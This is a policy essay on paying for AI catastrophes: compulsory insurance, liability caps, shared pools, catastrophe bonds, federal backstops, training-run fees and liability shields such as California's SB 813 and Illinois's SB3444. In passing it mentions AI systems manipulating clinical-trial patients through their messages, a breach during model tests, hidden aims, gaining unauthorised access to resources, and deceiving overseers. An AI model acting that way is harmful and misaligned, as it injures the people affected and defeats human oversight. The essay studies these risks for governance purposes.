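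Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. He argues that the same precautions, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do, often prevent both extreme harms and those that do affect the premium. He says the Hugging Face breach exposed the same failures that would lead to much worse disasters. He would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight for the risks the premium leaves out.

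Insurers would have required some useful precautions before July 2026. But they would choose them based on expected claims, so they would accept a filter that blocked harmful messages and left the system itself unchanged, just as a developer facing only ordinary damages would. Compulsory insurance therefore doesn't solve the problem that punitive damages for near misses are meant to solve.

### When no insurer will write the policy

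If a developer needs insurance to train a model and nobody will sell it, the mandate works as a ban. Trout expects this to happen if the requirement goes much above $500 million. For cover of a few hundred million, insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A $2 billion policy at 10% would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic or Google could easily afford if anyone offered it.

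If insurers understand an AI system and charge more to cover it than it will earn, the system probably isn't worth building. Weil describes a company forced to slow down for this reason as "the system working". But if insurers refuse coverage because they have no data, or because a single claim could ruin them, the refusal is much weaker evidence about the AI system, since they would refuse to cover safe and dangerous models alike.

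Trout thinks halting AI development for lack of insurance would be "a pyrrhic victory". He would press developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they failed, threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly, which he expects would cost more and achieve less. Either arrangement would make coverage available but weaken insurers' power to refuse it. Insurers forced to cover an industry can raise premiums or impose conditions, but may be unable to turn away a reckless company.

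Cover could also come from investors, through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds in which investors would put up money that they could lose if a defined disaster happened, and the developer would pay them regularly in return. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The bonds would bring in more money than insurers can offer, but bondholders probably wouldn't inspect the developer's laboratory, and Trout considers inspection a large part of the purpose of compulsory insurance.

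American law on space launches adjusts its insurance requirement so that it doesn't become a ban. According to SWK, a launch company must carry enough liability insurance to cover the largest probable loss, up to $500 million or the most it can buy on the world market at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. A similar rule for AI would keep developers in business when insurers withdrew. But it would also lower the required cover whenever insurers became more frightened, so the most alarming systems might be required to carry the least insurance.

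## Caps, shared pools and the state as payer of last resort

According to CSIS, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not insure commercial nuclear power on their own. The act requires reactor owners to buy private insurance, makes all of them contribute if an accident's damages exceed that insurance, and caps their liability. Several proposals for paying for an AI catastrophe copy parts of the act.

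### How Price-Anderson works

*The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists the act's purposes as encouraging private companies to build reactors, settling how victims could claim, and making sure money was available to pay them, but does not include making reactors safer.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners of US nuclear reactors buy $500 million of private cover for each site, as of 2025. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5% on the $158 million, together with the private cover, brings the limit to a little over $16 billion.

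Suppose an accident at one reactor did $10 billion of harm. Insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would owe $100 million for each reactor they own. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay 1% of the harm, though it would also lose the reactor. It could take more than four years to pay, because the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that this limit protects owners but may slow payments to victims.

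If an accident at one of today's commercial reactors exhausts the shared pool, the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to consider further relief. Congress would have to approve any payment, and the act specifies no source of funds. This is less than people often suggest when they describe the government as the third payer, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) do in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The government's direct promise to pay covers its own nuclear contractors and the operators of research reactors, according to an archived Energy Department page, *Price-Anderson Indemnification*.

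No accident has reached the second layer. When the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. This is good evidence that first-layer insurers pay modest claims quickly, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the industry would readily pay $15 billion for one company's accident, or what Congress would do next.

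### Strict, exclusive and capped

In 2024 Trout proposed similar rules for what he calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what the system damaged (such as a power grid). The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and capped.

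Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these harms at the lowest cost, and that the people operating a system can do less to prevent harm as it becomes more autonomous. Exclusive liability also helps insurers. Without it, one disaster could lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and a thousand of its customers, and an insurer that covered several of them would need enough money to pay all those claims.

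A disadvantage of exclusive liability is that other companies lose a reason to be careful. For example, if a court decided that Weil's clinical trial could easily have been a catastrophe, the patients could no longer sue the drug company, even though it could have caught the manipulation by checking the system's messages. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually limits only whom victims may sue, so the developer could still try to recover the money from the drug company. That would restore much of the incentive, but also some of the litigation that exclusive liability is meant to avoid.

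Trout favors a cap partly because he thinks the risks are so large and uncertain that premiums would be prohibitive without one. A company's liability already ends when its money runs out, so he argues that a cap set well above that point, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He also thinks AI may bring benefits to society that developers can't charge for, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable. He claims that a cap much above $200 billion or so would make developers do less without making them more careful.

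He offers no study to support the $200 billion figure. It was far more than an AI startup could pay in 2024, but Anthropic alone now has about that much. A cap at that level would therefore no longer be well above what the richest developers could pay. Compulsory insurance could not make up the difference, since he puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion.

Whether a higher cap would produce more care depends on which precautions are available. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Under a $200 billion cap, it would save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip it. If such precautions exist, Trout is wrong about care. He may be right if developers have already taken every precaution they know of, but they could still spend more on finding new ones. In 2025 Trout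 acknowledged that a cap could weaken care, though he expected the effect to be small if the cap was high enough.

Less activity isn't necessarily a drawback, either. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting, and the early release adds a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but under the cap the company expects to pay only $200 million, so it goes ahead. Weil wants liability to prevent releases like this.

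This is why he thinks caps suit people whose main aim is compensation. In a reply to Kevin Frazier on the LawAI site, he argues that liability scales automatically with risk, even when people disagree about how large the risk is. A cap stops that scaling at a figure legislators have to choose without knowing the risk. It would also leave little room for the punitive damages he proposes for near misses, which could run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cap would remove more of the pressure on AI developers than it did on reactor owners, who also answered to a regulator that could shut them down.

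### Making rivals pay

Price-Anderson charges the same amount for every reactor, however well its owner runs it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, but with unequal shares. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, its rivals would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue.

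Suppose a developer with $200 billion does $500 billion of harm, and the formula divides the remaining $300 billion among its four rivals in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. They would owe $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion. This potential liability would give each company a reason to watch the others and press them to be more careful. They would also gain from giving away safety tools, which are hard to profit from because competitors can copy them. Friedman expects the companies to make safety agreements and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

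The $1 billion precaution is worth taking only for someone with $2 trillion to lose. The proposal would help because a developer with $200 billion and rivals with $1.8 trillion have that much to lose between them. The rivals would still have to discover that the developer was skipping the precaution, which is difficult when companies keep their methods secret. They would then have to agree on how to make the developer take it or who should pay.

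A developer might take less care if it knew that its rivals would cover the excess. Friedman would prevent this by making the developer spend everything it had before its rivals paid victims anything. But he worries that bankruptcy might stop a developer that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. He therefore considers letting the rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan to the developer.

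The formula has a weakness he doesn't address, because computing power, parameters and revenue only measure a company's size. A developer that doubled its safety budget would owe the same share as before, while one that trained a smaller model would owe less. The formula therefore gives developers much more reason to scale back than to make the same work safer.

The companies might also collude. Friedman suggests that the statute could exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate on safety. Meeting to discuss safety would also give them a chance to agree on prices or on keeping incidents quiet. Large companies would also have a new reason to keep startups out of the market, since a startup with $1 billion could do $100 billion of harm and leave the others to pay $99 billion. Excluding it might be good for safety, but outsiders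 would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

The scheme also pays only after a court finds the developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, so victims who can't prove their case get nothing from it. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The whole industry probably could not pay for a disaster of that size, especially since a disaster blamed on AI would reduce the value of every AI company just when the companies had to pay.

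### Borrowing from investors

Developers could also pay investors to bear part of the loss, through the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another 8% to 12% for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million, roughly what a single nuclear site must carry in private insurance. The fund might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still at most 1% of the cost of a $500 billion disaster.

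The payment would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of safety practices, to reward safer developers, but nobody has built such an index yet. The bond contract also needs a clear test of when to pay. Waiting for a court award would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some limit, would be quicker, but nobody knows which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe. The fund could instead pay when losses across the industry passed a set total. That would avoid disputes over whose system was responsible, but it would weaken each company's incentive to be careful.

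Ordinary catastrophe bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes don't usually cause stock market crashes. An AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time as the bonds, so investors would want a higher return or would have to bet against those shares as well. Trout and colleagues add that this kind of cover is expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Bond prices would reflect how dangerous AI is, as some supporters hope, only if investors could find out what the developers know.

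### A federal backstop

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and airlines and builders could not meet the insurance conditions in their loans. The federal government then agreed to share the largest losses, and insurers returned to the market. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would withdraw in a similar way after an AI disaster, and that their withdrawal could do more economic damage than the disaster itself.

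CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI with layers like those of Price-Anderson. Private companies would bear the first $500 million or so, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. Congress would design the backstop now but activate it only after a national database of AI incidents showed what kinds of losses to expect.

The database might never contain anything resembling a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests a partial remedy, borrowed from the terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury makes all but the smallest insurers in that programme estimate what an imagined attack would cost them. The 2026 exercise includes a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia. A similar exercise for AI would give Congress estimates before a catastrophe, although insurers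 would be partly guessing.

Congress would also have to define which events the backstop covers. CSIS warns of disputes like the one that followed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident. To avoid such disputes, CSIS proposes that the statute specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

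CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if it never triggered. That is true of the federal budget, but a promise to pay can change what developers do as soon as Congress makes it. The table compares a shared pool with the other schemes in the same $500 billion disaster. It assumes that five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion pool, and that Congress follows Price-Anderson and limits their liability to these contributions. It ignores the developer's other debts and counts all five developers' bonds as a single $500 million fund.

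| Scheme | Developer at fault pays | Insurers, rivals or investors pay | Government pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $300 billion |
| Shared residual liability | $200 billion | $300 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Catastrophe bonds | $200 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | $299.5 billion |
| Federal backstop with limited liability | $4 billion | $16.5 billion | $479.5 billion | $0 |

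The federal backstop serves victims very well, but it cuts the developer's bill from $200 billion to $4 billion. CSIS puts federal money above industry money so that companies still have a financial reason to prevent disasters, but $4 billion is a small loss for a company with $200 billion. Congress could fix this by making the developer spend its own money before the federal layer begins, just as Friedman would make it do before its rivals had to pay.

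Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful, but they note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. A proposal for federal cyber reinsurance from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, would make insurers bear part of the loss, cap the government's total payment and recover some of the money afterwards. These measures limit the cost to taxpayers, but they make developers more careful only if a developer pays more when its own conduct is riskier.

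The best argument for a formal backstop is that the government would probably help the victims of a huge disaster whatever it had said beforehand, so it may as well ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security rules, disclosure and contributions from developers. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private company could run. But Congress may not act until something goes badly wrong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a federal backstop as the option that could absorb the most loss but has the weakest near-term political prospects.

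### A fee for every training run

In his other 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee before each large training run and, in return, cover their liability for disasters too large to insure. He offers this as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages, since developers would face a known bill now instead of a small chance of an enormous one later.

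Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely it was. Some of the best-informed experts work for the developers, who want low fees, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn a reward for accurate predictions, plus an information score that is high when their answer is more common than the group expected. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave that answer to the average share that people predicted.

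Suppose the survey asks whether the next generation of models is dangerous. Everyone starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. They know that 60% of experts will have seen worrying evidence if the models are dangerous, and 20% if they are not. An expert who has seen such evidence now thinks there is a 75% chance of danger, and predicts that 50% of respondents will say yes. An expert who has seen none predicts 33%.

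If the models are dangerous, 60% say yes, compared with an average prediction of about 43% (a geometric mean). Each yes then earns about 0.5 points, using base-2 logarithms, and each no loses about the same. If the models are safe, only 20% say yes, and yes answers lose points. Since the worried expert thinks danger is more likely, she expects to gain 0.16 points by saying yes and to lose 0.28 by saying no. She therefore does better by answering honestly, even though nobody may ever learn whether the models were dangerous. This makes the method attractive for catastrophic risks, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to check the answers. A developer's staff could also reveal how worried they were without revealing the secrets that worried them.

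The method depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. In the example everyone started with the same beliefs, but experts on AI risk do not. The group also has to be large enough, and the necessary size depends on what people believed beforehand, which the organisers don't know. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to chatbots, describes this problem and also reports that honest answers earn a much smaller reward when respondents already know how the group tends to answer. Trout would forbid participants to run their own surveys just before the official one, but other people's results may already be public. For example, Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%.

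Respondents could also coordinate. In the example, if everyone agreed to swap their yes and no answers, they would earn the same scores. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

Developers would still have a reason to lie. If an answer could cut a company's fee by billions, the reward for honesty would have to be enormous. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer could then no longer lower its fee by understating the risk, but it would have a reason to overstate the risk, because that could raise its competitors' fees.

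Even honest answers may be wrong, and the fee could be too high for anyone to pay. If the loss of humanity is again valued at $80 quadrillion, the fee for a training run with one ten-thousandth of that 5% risk (1 in 200,000) would be $400 billion, and the programme would amount to a ban. If the median answer for a single run were 1 in 100 million, the fee would be $800 million, which the largest developers could afford.

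The fee also depends mainly on computing power. Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for a similar promise because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to be careful about anything except the plant's size. His own fee would have much the same fault unless the survey covered each developer separately. He seems to have something like this in mind when he mentions individualised fees.

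After an extinction, the government could not compensate anyone either, as Trout acknowledges in a footnote. For that part of the risk, the fee is effectively a tax. Its clear advantage over the other schemes is that it charges for harm that nobody could ever compensate. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee, but almost nothing to an insurance premium or a bond payment.

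Since the money could not help victims in that case, Trout would spend it on preventing the disaster. Developers would contribute to safety research projects of their choice, and the government would add more when several of them backed the same project. Under the quadratic financing formula he borrows, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. A company could collect $12 million of public money by secretly giving three others $1 million each to contribute to its project, so officials would have to watch for collusion here too.

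## Safety rules, safe harbours and liability shields

Insurance, caps and fees leave developers to work out how to make their systems safe. A government can also write safety rules and penalise developers that break them. It then has to decide how those rules affect lawsuits, particularly whether victims may still sue a developer that obeyed them all.

### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one. Most tort cases settle before a court rules and the rest can take years, so judges may be slow to establish what a careful AI developer should do. Judges also sometimes refuse to impose liability for an enormous harm because doing so seems unfair or unwise. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved, for example when a thief uses a model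 to get someone's password and steal her savings.

They would still keep tort suits alongside regulation. An industry can lobby one agency more easily than it can influence courts in fifty states, and the prospect of damages gives companies another reason to obey rules that regulators can't easily check.

Weil would rely mainly on liability and use rules to fill the gaps. His main reason is that developers create risks that fall on other people, and liability addresses this directly by making developers pay for the harm. He also thinks regulators know less than the labs, so they would probably set some rules too strictly and others too loosely. If a precaution is clearly worthwhile, he says, a lab that expects to pay for harm will very likely take it anyway. Rules also do little to make companies look for precautions that nobody has invented yet, but strict liability gives them a reason to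 look. Once a judge has decided that strict liability applies, the court doesn't need an agreed list of safety measures, because it no longer matters how careful the developer was.

This argument is good for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as hidden aims in a very capable system, but weaker for familiar precautions. For instance, officials could have required OpenAI to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach without knowing anything OpenAI didn't. Strict liability might have made OpenAI do this anyway, as Weil could reply, but in the largest disasters a developer would pay for only a small part of the harm even under strict liability, so officials may still need to require familiar precautions.

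Weil thinks security rules may be warranted, along with direct government help, because a lab may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers however much it would owe after a theft. Tort suits would also be much less effective if a government took over the labs, or if foreign courts refused to enforce judgments against labs. He thinks a treaty on enforcing such judgments, particularly between the United States and China, would help a lot but may not be feasible.

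Ramakrishnan has changed his mind since that exchange. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought such abilities were emerging and called for urgent regulation.

He also points out that the threat of a large judgment can make a company more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has caused a disaster and expects a court to award the victims $80 billion in three years. Its owners stand to lose everything. A rushed new model has a 10% chance of earning $100 billion, which would leave them $70 billion after paying the victims, and a 90% chance of causing a second disaster. The gamble is worth an expected $7 billion to the owners. A regulator with the power to stop the release would not have to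 rely on the owners' incentives.

Ramakrishnan lists ways legislatures could strengthen liability. For example, they could make directors personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after skipping a precaution that a comparable developer used. This partly answers Weil's worry that regulators know too little, because the list of precautions would come from competitors' practice. But developers might then keep their precautions secret or agree not to adopt expensive ones. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough.

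### What a broken rule proves

A safety rule can help a plaintiff even if it doesn't mention lawsuits. When a defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a statute had required a person to check the messages that AI systems send to drug trial volunteers, the patients in Weil's clinical trial example would not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have checked the messages. They would still have to show that checking would have exposed the manipulation.

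Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. A radio cost very little compared with the cargo at risk in a storm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) concludes that courts could use voluntary AI standards as evidence of what is reasonable, whatever the rest of the industry does. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues believe that many labs had no such plan and were therefore already in breach of a duty of care.

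That seems too strong. The plan is one of many suggestions in a document that companies may apply as they see fit, and a plaintiff would have to show that a plan would have prevented her injury. But a company that publicly endorsed the guidance and then ignored it would have to explain why to a jury.

Kierans and colleagues mainly want developers to keep better records and let outsiders inspect them. Their model is aircraft software, whose makers must document every stage of development and let the authorities audit the documents. An AI developer would record the abilities it discovered during training, its safety tests and its reasons for going ahead, and a truly independent board could halt the work. Victims could use these records to find out what a company should have done differently, which is now difficult.

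The paper presents this as good for developers too, since records can prove that a company was careful. But records can also prove that a company ignored a warning, which is why Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to make companies investigate less. Companies with something to hide would presumably keep minimal records unless the law required or rewarded fuller ones. Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding developers with a federal certificate that would cap their liability if they met its conditions.

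Research on nuclear safety in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the authorities and the industry followed formal procedures while overlooking knowledge that made them uncomfortable. Companies might likewise meet the formal requirements for a certificate while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge about safety.

### What a shield could buy

By default, a company that obeys every safety rule can still lose a lawsuit. Its compliance is evidence that it took reasonable care, but the jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. A liability shield protects a company from lawsuits, usually only if it meets stated safety conditions.

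The best argument for a shield is that it could lead developers to do more about safety than the threat of lawsuits does. Suppose a developer's system is expected to cause $400 million of harm a year, and a $90 million safety programme would cut that to $100 million. Many victims can't prove their cases, so the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. The table shows what the developer would do with and without a shield.

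| | Developer pays for safety | Developer pays in damages | Developer's total | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme, no shield | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Programme, no shield | $90 million | $25 million | $115 million | $100 million |
| Programme, with a shield as the reward | $90 million | $0 | $90 million | $100 million |
| Shield in return for paperwork only | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $400 million |

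The developer runs the programme only if it has the shield. The programme costs $90 million and reduces the harm by $300 million. The shield also lets the developer know its costs in advance, without having to guess what juries will do. The remaining victims get nothing, but there are far fewer of them.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the conditions. If officials accept paperwork, the developer saves $99 million and the harm does not change.

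Even a well-designed shield discourages further improvement. Suppose that after running the programme, the developer could spend another $10 million to cut the harm from $100 million to $20 million. Without a shield, it would spend the money because doing so would save it $20 million in damages, but with a shield it would save nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues particularly worry about this effect because AI safety practice is so new that freezing it at today's standard would be harmful.

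A liability shield is a weak incentive for developers to take precautions against catastrophes. A developer with $200 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm expects to pay at most $200 million in damages, so immunity from damages is worth roughly that much to it. If the shield required a $1 billion precaution that would halve the risk, a developer considering only damages would decline it. Its owners might be willing to pay more, because bankruptcy would also cost them the company's future profits. A compulsory rule would require the precaution regardless of what they were willing to pay.

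Supporters of private governance would use a liability shield to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. The government would license private expert bodies to set standards and certify developers that chose to join. In one version, the shield would protect certified developers only from suits over their customers' misuse of a model. Developers could still be held liable if a system misbehaved without anyone asking it to, so they would still have an incentive to prevent a loss of control. But the shield would also protect a certified developer whose customer used its model to build a biological weapon.

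### California's SB 813

California considered a much broader version. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would originally have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage caused by a certified system, except claims of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

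The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Her family could not sue the company or the developer. The company would also have had a reason not to look for problems, because the less it knew, the harder it would be to show that it meant harm.

The certifying bodies would have competed for developers' business, which would have given them a reason to go easy on their customers. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation, for example after a certified system did significant harm, but could not have changed the body's plans. Applicants would have audited their own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

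McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the shield, so that a court would presume the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the plaintiff produced evidence that it had not. This would have changed little in an ordinary negligence suit, because the plaintiff already has to produce evidence of carelessness. It could have mattered more if California's courts had adopted Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which would let a plaintiff reach the jury with the accident as the only evidence.

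By January 2026, the liability shield had been removed from California's SB 813. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators before a vote, *SB 813* (2026), lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives".

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer contains a liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is close to how courts would treat it without the law. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable either.

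The remaining scheme is voluntary. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set requirements for independent verification organisations, which developers can hire to assess the risks of AI systems. The payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

A developer could ignore SB 813 completely, or pass an audit that missed its system's most dangerous capabilities, and the risk of catastrophe would be no lower. But its victims could still sue, which they could not have done under the original bill. The new law probably adds little pressure on a reckless developer, but it might help a careful one prove its care credibly, if the auditors are good. BSA, a software industry group, doubted in August 2026 that the bill did enough to ensure good auditing, and thought verification methods were still too immature for the state to favour any of them.

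### Illinois and the hundredth victim

Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded AI developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on their websites. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, with further conditions on how the model was involved. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

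OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills, and reports that critics found the bill unusually permissive.

Under this threshold, a developer could have owed less for causing more harm. At $10 million a life, a careless developer whose model killed 99 people could have owed $990 million, while one whose model killed 100 could have owed nothing. If the system in the clinical trial had seriously injured 99 of the 100 patients, they could all have sued its developer, but if it had injured all 100, the shield might have blocked their claims, depending on how a court read the rest of the definition.

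The bill would have removed liability for everything short of recklessness once harm passed $1 billion. Anthropic could pay about $200 billion, so the bill would have shielded a developer of that size from liability for harms between $1 billion and $200 billion, which it could pay for in full and where liability is most useful. A defender of the bill could say that it gave up very little, because no company could pay for a real catastrophe, and that the public would at least get to read the developers' safety plans. That would be a fair point about a $10 trillion disaster.

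Instead of following the bill's own publication requirements, a developer could also have qualified for the shield by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The European rules require companies to evaluate their most capable models and reduce the risks they find, so that route might have made a catastrophe less likely. But a developer that wanted only the shield would presumably have taken the cheapest route, publishing a protocol and leaving its systems unchanged. It would still have been protected from negligence suits over the worst harms those systems might cause.

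On 22 May the Illinois senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, and the General Assembly had recorded no further progress by June. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, and became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only state officials can enforce the law, so victims can't sue for breaches. That would not by itself stop them from suing for negligence and using a bad audit as evidence.

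The audit requirement addresses catastrophic risk better than the shield would have, because developers can't opt out of it. Its value depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a developer has followed its own published plan, a developer that follows a weak plan will pass.

### When federal law displaces state law

One argument for a shield is that developers face fifty different bodies of tort law. States disagree, for example, about whether the victims of a mass shooting can sue the gun's manufacturer, and they may disagree just as much about AI models that criminals misuse. But neither California nor Illinois could have solved this problem, because a developer with a shield in one state could still be sued under another's law, and only Congress can replace the tort law of all fifty states.

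Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Whether it blocks a lawsuit depends largely on what Congress wrote. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient, and the Supreme Court held that he could not sue its maker under state law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed safety review, and Congress had forbidden states to add requirements of their own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after being injected with an anti-nausea drug, and the Court upheld her verdict even though the agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had not barred suits over prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning.

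Heavy federal regulation doesn't automatically displace punitive damages either. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state from awarding them over a worker's exposure to plutonium. If Congress regulated AI without addressing lawsuits, a state that had adopted the punitive damages Weil proposes might therefore be able to keep them.

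A federal AI law modelled on the medical device rules would shield every developer whose model passed review from liability, leaving the public to rely entirely on the reviewers. Reviewers can learn a lot about a catheter by inflating it until it bursts, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model will deceive its overseers two years from now, so a dangerous model could pass.

Congress could also block state law without putting anything in its place. In 2025 the House passed a temporary ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. To the extent that the ban blocked state liability rules, as Weil feared, it would have given developers a liability shield without requiring them to do anything about safety.

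Democrats in Congress took the opposite approach in two proposals published on 7 October 2026. A House member's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, while the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" risks, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so neither proposal could easily become law. Together they resemble the combination that van der Merwe and colleagues recommended in 2024, in which safety rules and lawsuits support each other. A Congress that wanted both would still have to decide whether developers could use compliance with the catastrophe rules as a defence when victims sued.

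## Does liability follow from treating AI harm as a model defect?

Whether Congress shields developers or gives victims new rights, it has to decide why a developer should pay for what its system does. Many people start from the idea of a faulty product. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The harm came from a flaw in the model.
2. A flaw has a maker.
3. Makers answer for their flawed products.
4. So the developer pays.

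Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, came close to defending this argument. They reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a data-driven system failed and hurt somebody. In one case, a Michigan system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. They complained that scholars debated the ethics of such systems without asking whether they worked. They thought the law could deal with a broken product much more easily, writing that "[w]here AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find."

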